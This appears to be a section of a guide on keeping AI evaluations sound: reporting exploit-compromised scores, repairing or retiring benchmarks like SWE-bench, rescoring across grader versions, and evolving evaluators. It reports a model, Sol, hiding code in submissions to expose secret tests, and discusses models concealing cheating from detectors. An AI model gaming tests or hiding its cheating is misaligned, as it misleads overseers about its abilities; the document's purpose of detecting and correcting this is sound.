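In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training could push a model to conceal its intentions. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, and would worry more if later models showed much less of it. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better, and only evidence from outside the detector can show which. It is safer to close the shortcut itself, which removes the reward for disguise, and to have at least one detector that is not used in training or in choosing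 which model version to keep.

### Reporting a compromised score

METR's evaluation of Sol shows how much a score depends on how the designer counts exploits found in a finished run. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes successfully half the time, measured in hours of work for a skilled person. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests.

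| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

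Suppose that out of 100 attempts, 40 succeed honestly, 40 fail and 20 are exploits. Counting the exploits as failures gives a score of 40%, counting them as successes gives 60%, and leaving them out gives 50%. If the agent had worked honestly throughout, it would have scored between 40% and 60%. The 50% figure is right only if the agent would have solved those 20 tasks as often as the others. This assumption was especially weak in METR's data, because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the results for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

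Closing the loophole and rerunning the test is better than counting exploits as failures or leaving them out. When Cursor closed the leaks in SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 still scored 73%. Counting the fixes it had looked up as failures would have given about 32%, and leaving them out would have given about 71%. Counting exploits as failures can therefore greatly understate what a model can do, which matters when the score is meant to show that the model is not dangerous.

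If a new run isn't possible, the report should give the score under each treatment, with the number of exploits and a few examples. It should not give a headline number if the treatments would lead to different decisions. A shop choosing an agent can use the lowest score, because it wants to know what the agent achieves without exploits, but a safety assessor should also consider the highest.

### Repair or retirement

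Some faults are in the test rather than the learner. OpenAI repaired the coding benchmark SWE-bench once and later retired it. According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, many of the original tests were too specific or unrelated to the problem, and many task descriptions were too vague. The repaired version had 500 tasks.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using that version too. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 138 tasks (27.6%) that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) reports that 35.5% of the audited tasks required function names that the instructions didn't mention, and 18.8% tested for unrelated features. Models from three companies also reproduced the original fixes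 exactly, which suggests that the models had seen those fixes in training.

The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 tasks were faulty. If their tests reject every honest solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. A model could score above 84% by remembering the expected function names, so further gains might have reflected memory more than skill.

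The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that models often failed, and overly strict tests are more common among such tasks. Overly lenient tests are more likely to occur in tasks that models pass, so an audit should sample those tasks too.

An evaluation is worth repairing when the faults affect identifiable tasks and the designer can rescore old results without them. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI maintains its evaluation by blocking network access, removing the project history that contains later fixes, and publishing dated notes on changes to its setup. A test whose answers have leaked into training data needs new tasks, because repairing the test can't remove them from what a model has learned. A test should also be retired when the remaining room for improvement is no larger than the errors in the test.

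A replacement benchmark also needs an audit. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

### Comparing scores across versions

Changing a grader during a run makes the learner's progress hard to interpret. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) recommends scoring saved versions of the system with both the old and the new grader. Suppose the mail-order shop tightens its grader after round 10, and the agent's score then falls from 80% to 74% by round 20. Rescoring gives the hypothetical results below.

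| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions from round 10 | 80% | 66% |
| Instructions from round 20 | 87% | 74% |

The score fell 6 points because stricter grading lowered it by 14 while learning raised it by 8, as measured with the new grader. The gain measured with the old grader is similar, at 7 points. A large difference between the two gains would suggest that the agent had been learning to exploit a fault in one of the graders.

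If the tasks haven't changed, the shop can regrade the saved replies without rerunning the agent. It should also save the work of rejected candidates. In SpecBench's compiler run, regrading with combined tests would have put the discarded compiler well ahead of the table that replaced it.

Gong and colleagues also advise keeping a fixed outside reference that is not used to choose updates, and scoring some of the same systems with successive versions of the evaluator. A long project needs both a fixed reference and a changing one, because a fixed reference gradually loses coverage as new kinds of failure appear, and scores from a changing one are harder to compare over time. The survey did not test these recommendations experimentally.

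### Evaluators that evolve with the learner

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, go further and make the evaluator part of the search. Their system evolves workspaces of code that contain both an agent for a task, such as writing papers, and an evaluator, such as a paper reviewer. The system works in periods called epochs:

1. One evaluator stays frozen for the whole epoch and grades every candidate agent.
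2. Meanwhile, the search produces rival evaluators and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of cases with outside labels, such as proofs that people have graded.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival takes over only if it does better on the anchor than the current evaluator.
4. After a takeover, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the agents, their work and any scores from other sources, and regrades old work only when the search returns to it.

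Step 3 compares evaluators by a cautious estimate of their accuracy, the 5th percentile of the plausible range. An evaluator that is right on 9 of 10 cases gets about 64%, while one that is right on 45 of 50 gets about 80%. This makes an evaluator less likely to take over through luck. Each epoch is twice as long as the one before, so total regrading is at most twice the number of evaluations in the search.

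Scores from different epochs aren't comparable if they come from different evaluators, so the same outside judges later graded the best paper writers and provers from all epochs.

The baseline was a similar search with a frozen evaluator. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the evolving system's best agent solved 23 of 28 held-out tasks (82.1%), and the baseline's best agent solved 21 (75.0%). On a larger set of 166 coding tasks, the evolving system led by only three tasks (71.7% to 69.9%), although its search used fewer tokens. Neither result is strong evidence that the evolving system produces a better coding agent.

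The results for papers are clearer. A panel of four automated reviewers accepted 40.5% of papers by the best evolved writer and 21.8% of the baseline's. Without the system's own reviewer on the panel, the figures are about 44% and 26%, so the lead doesn't depend on that reviewer. On proofs, the same system's lead over a human design disappeared without its own grader. No human expert judged any of these papers or proofs.

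A separate test shows why the evaluator had to change. A frozen reviewer eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's papers, so its score no longer distinguished good papers from bad. To make later reviewers stricter, the system collected the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of both human and AI papers, but it judged only 80% of held-out human papers correctly, compared with 88% for the baseline's reviewer. Equal acceptance rates are also fair only if the AI papers were as good as the human ones, which nobody checked.

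Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the anchor limits the whole method. If its labels are biased, the evaluators will have the same bias, and even with good labels, they can't reward better judgement than the labels reflect. Repeatedly choosing evaluators on the same anchor cases also risks the overfitting that comes with any reused test set. The method reduces the resources needed for regrading, but people still have to supply the anchor and keep it sound.

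### A maintenance schedule

The intervals below suit a loop that runs every day. A slower project can stretch them.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Every run | Record the evaluator's version, save all outputs, and grade one known solution and one empty answer |
| Every week | Read the flagged attempts and 60 random unflagged ones; if none of the 60 is an exploit, the rate among unflagged attempts is probably below 5% |
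| Every new model | Run a set of impossible tasks and measure the detectors' misses and false alarms again |
| Every change to the grader | Rescore saved work, run both versions side by side for at least one round, and start a new series of scores |
| Every three months | Audit tasks that nearly always fail and a sample of those that pass, check for leaked answers, and decide whether to repair or retire the test |
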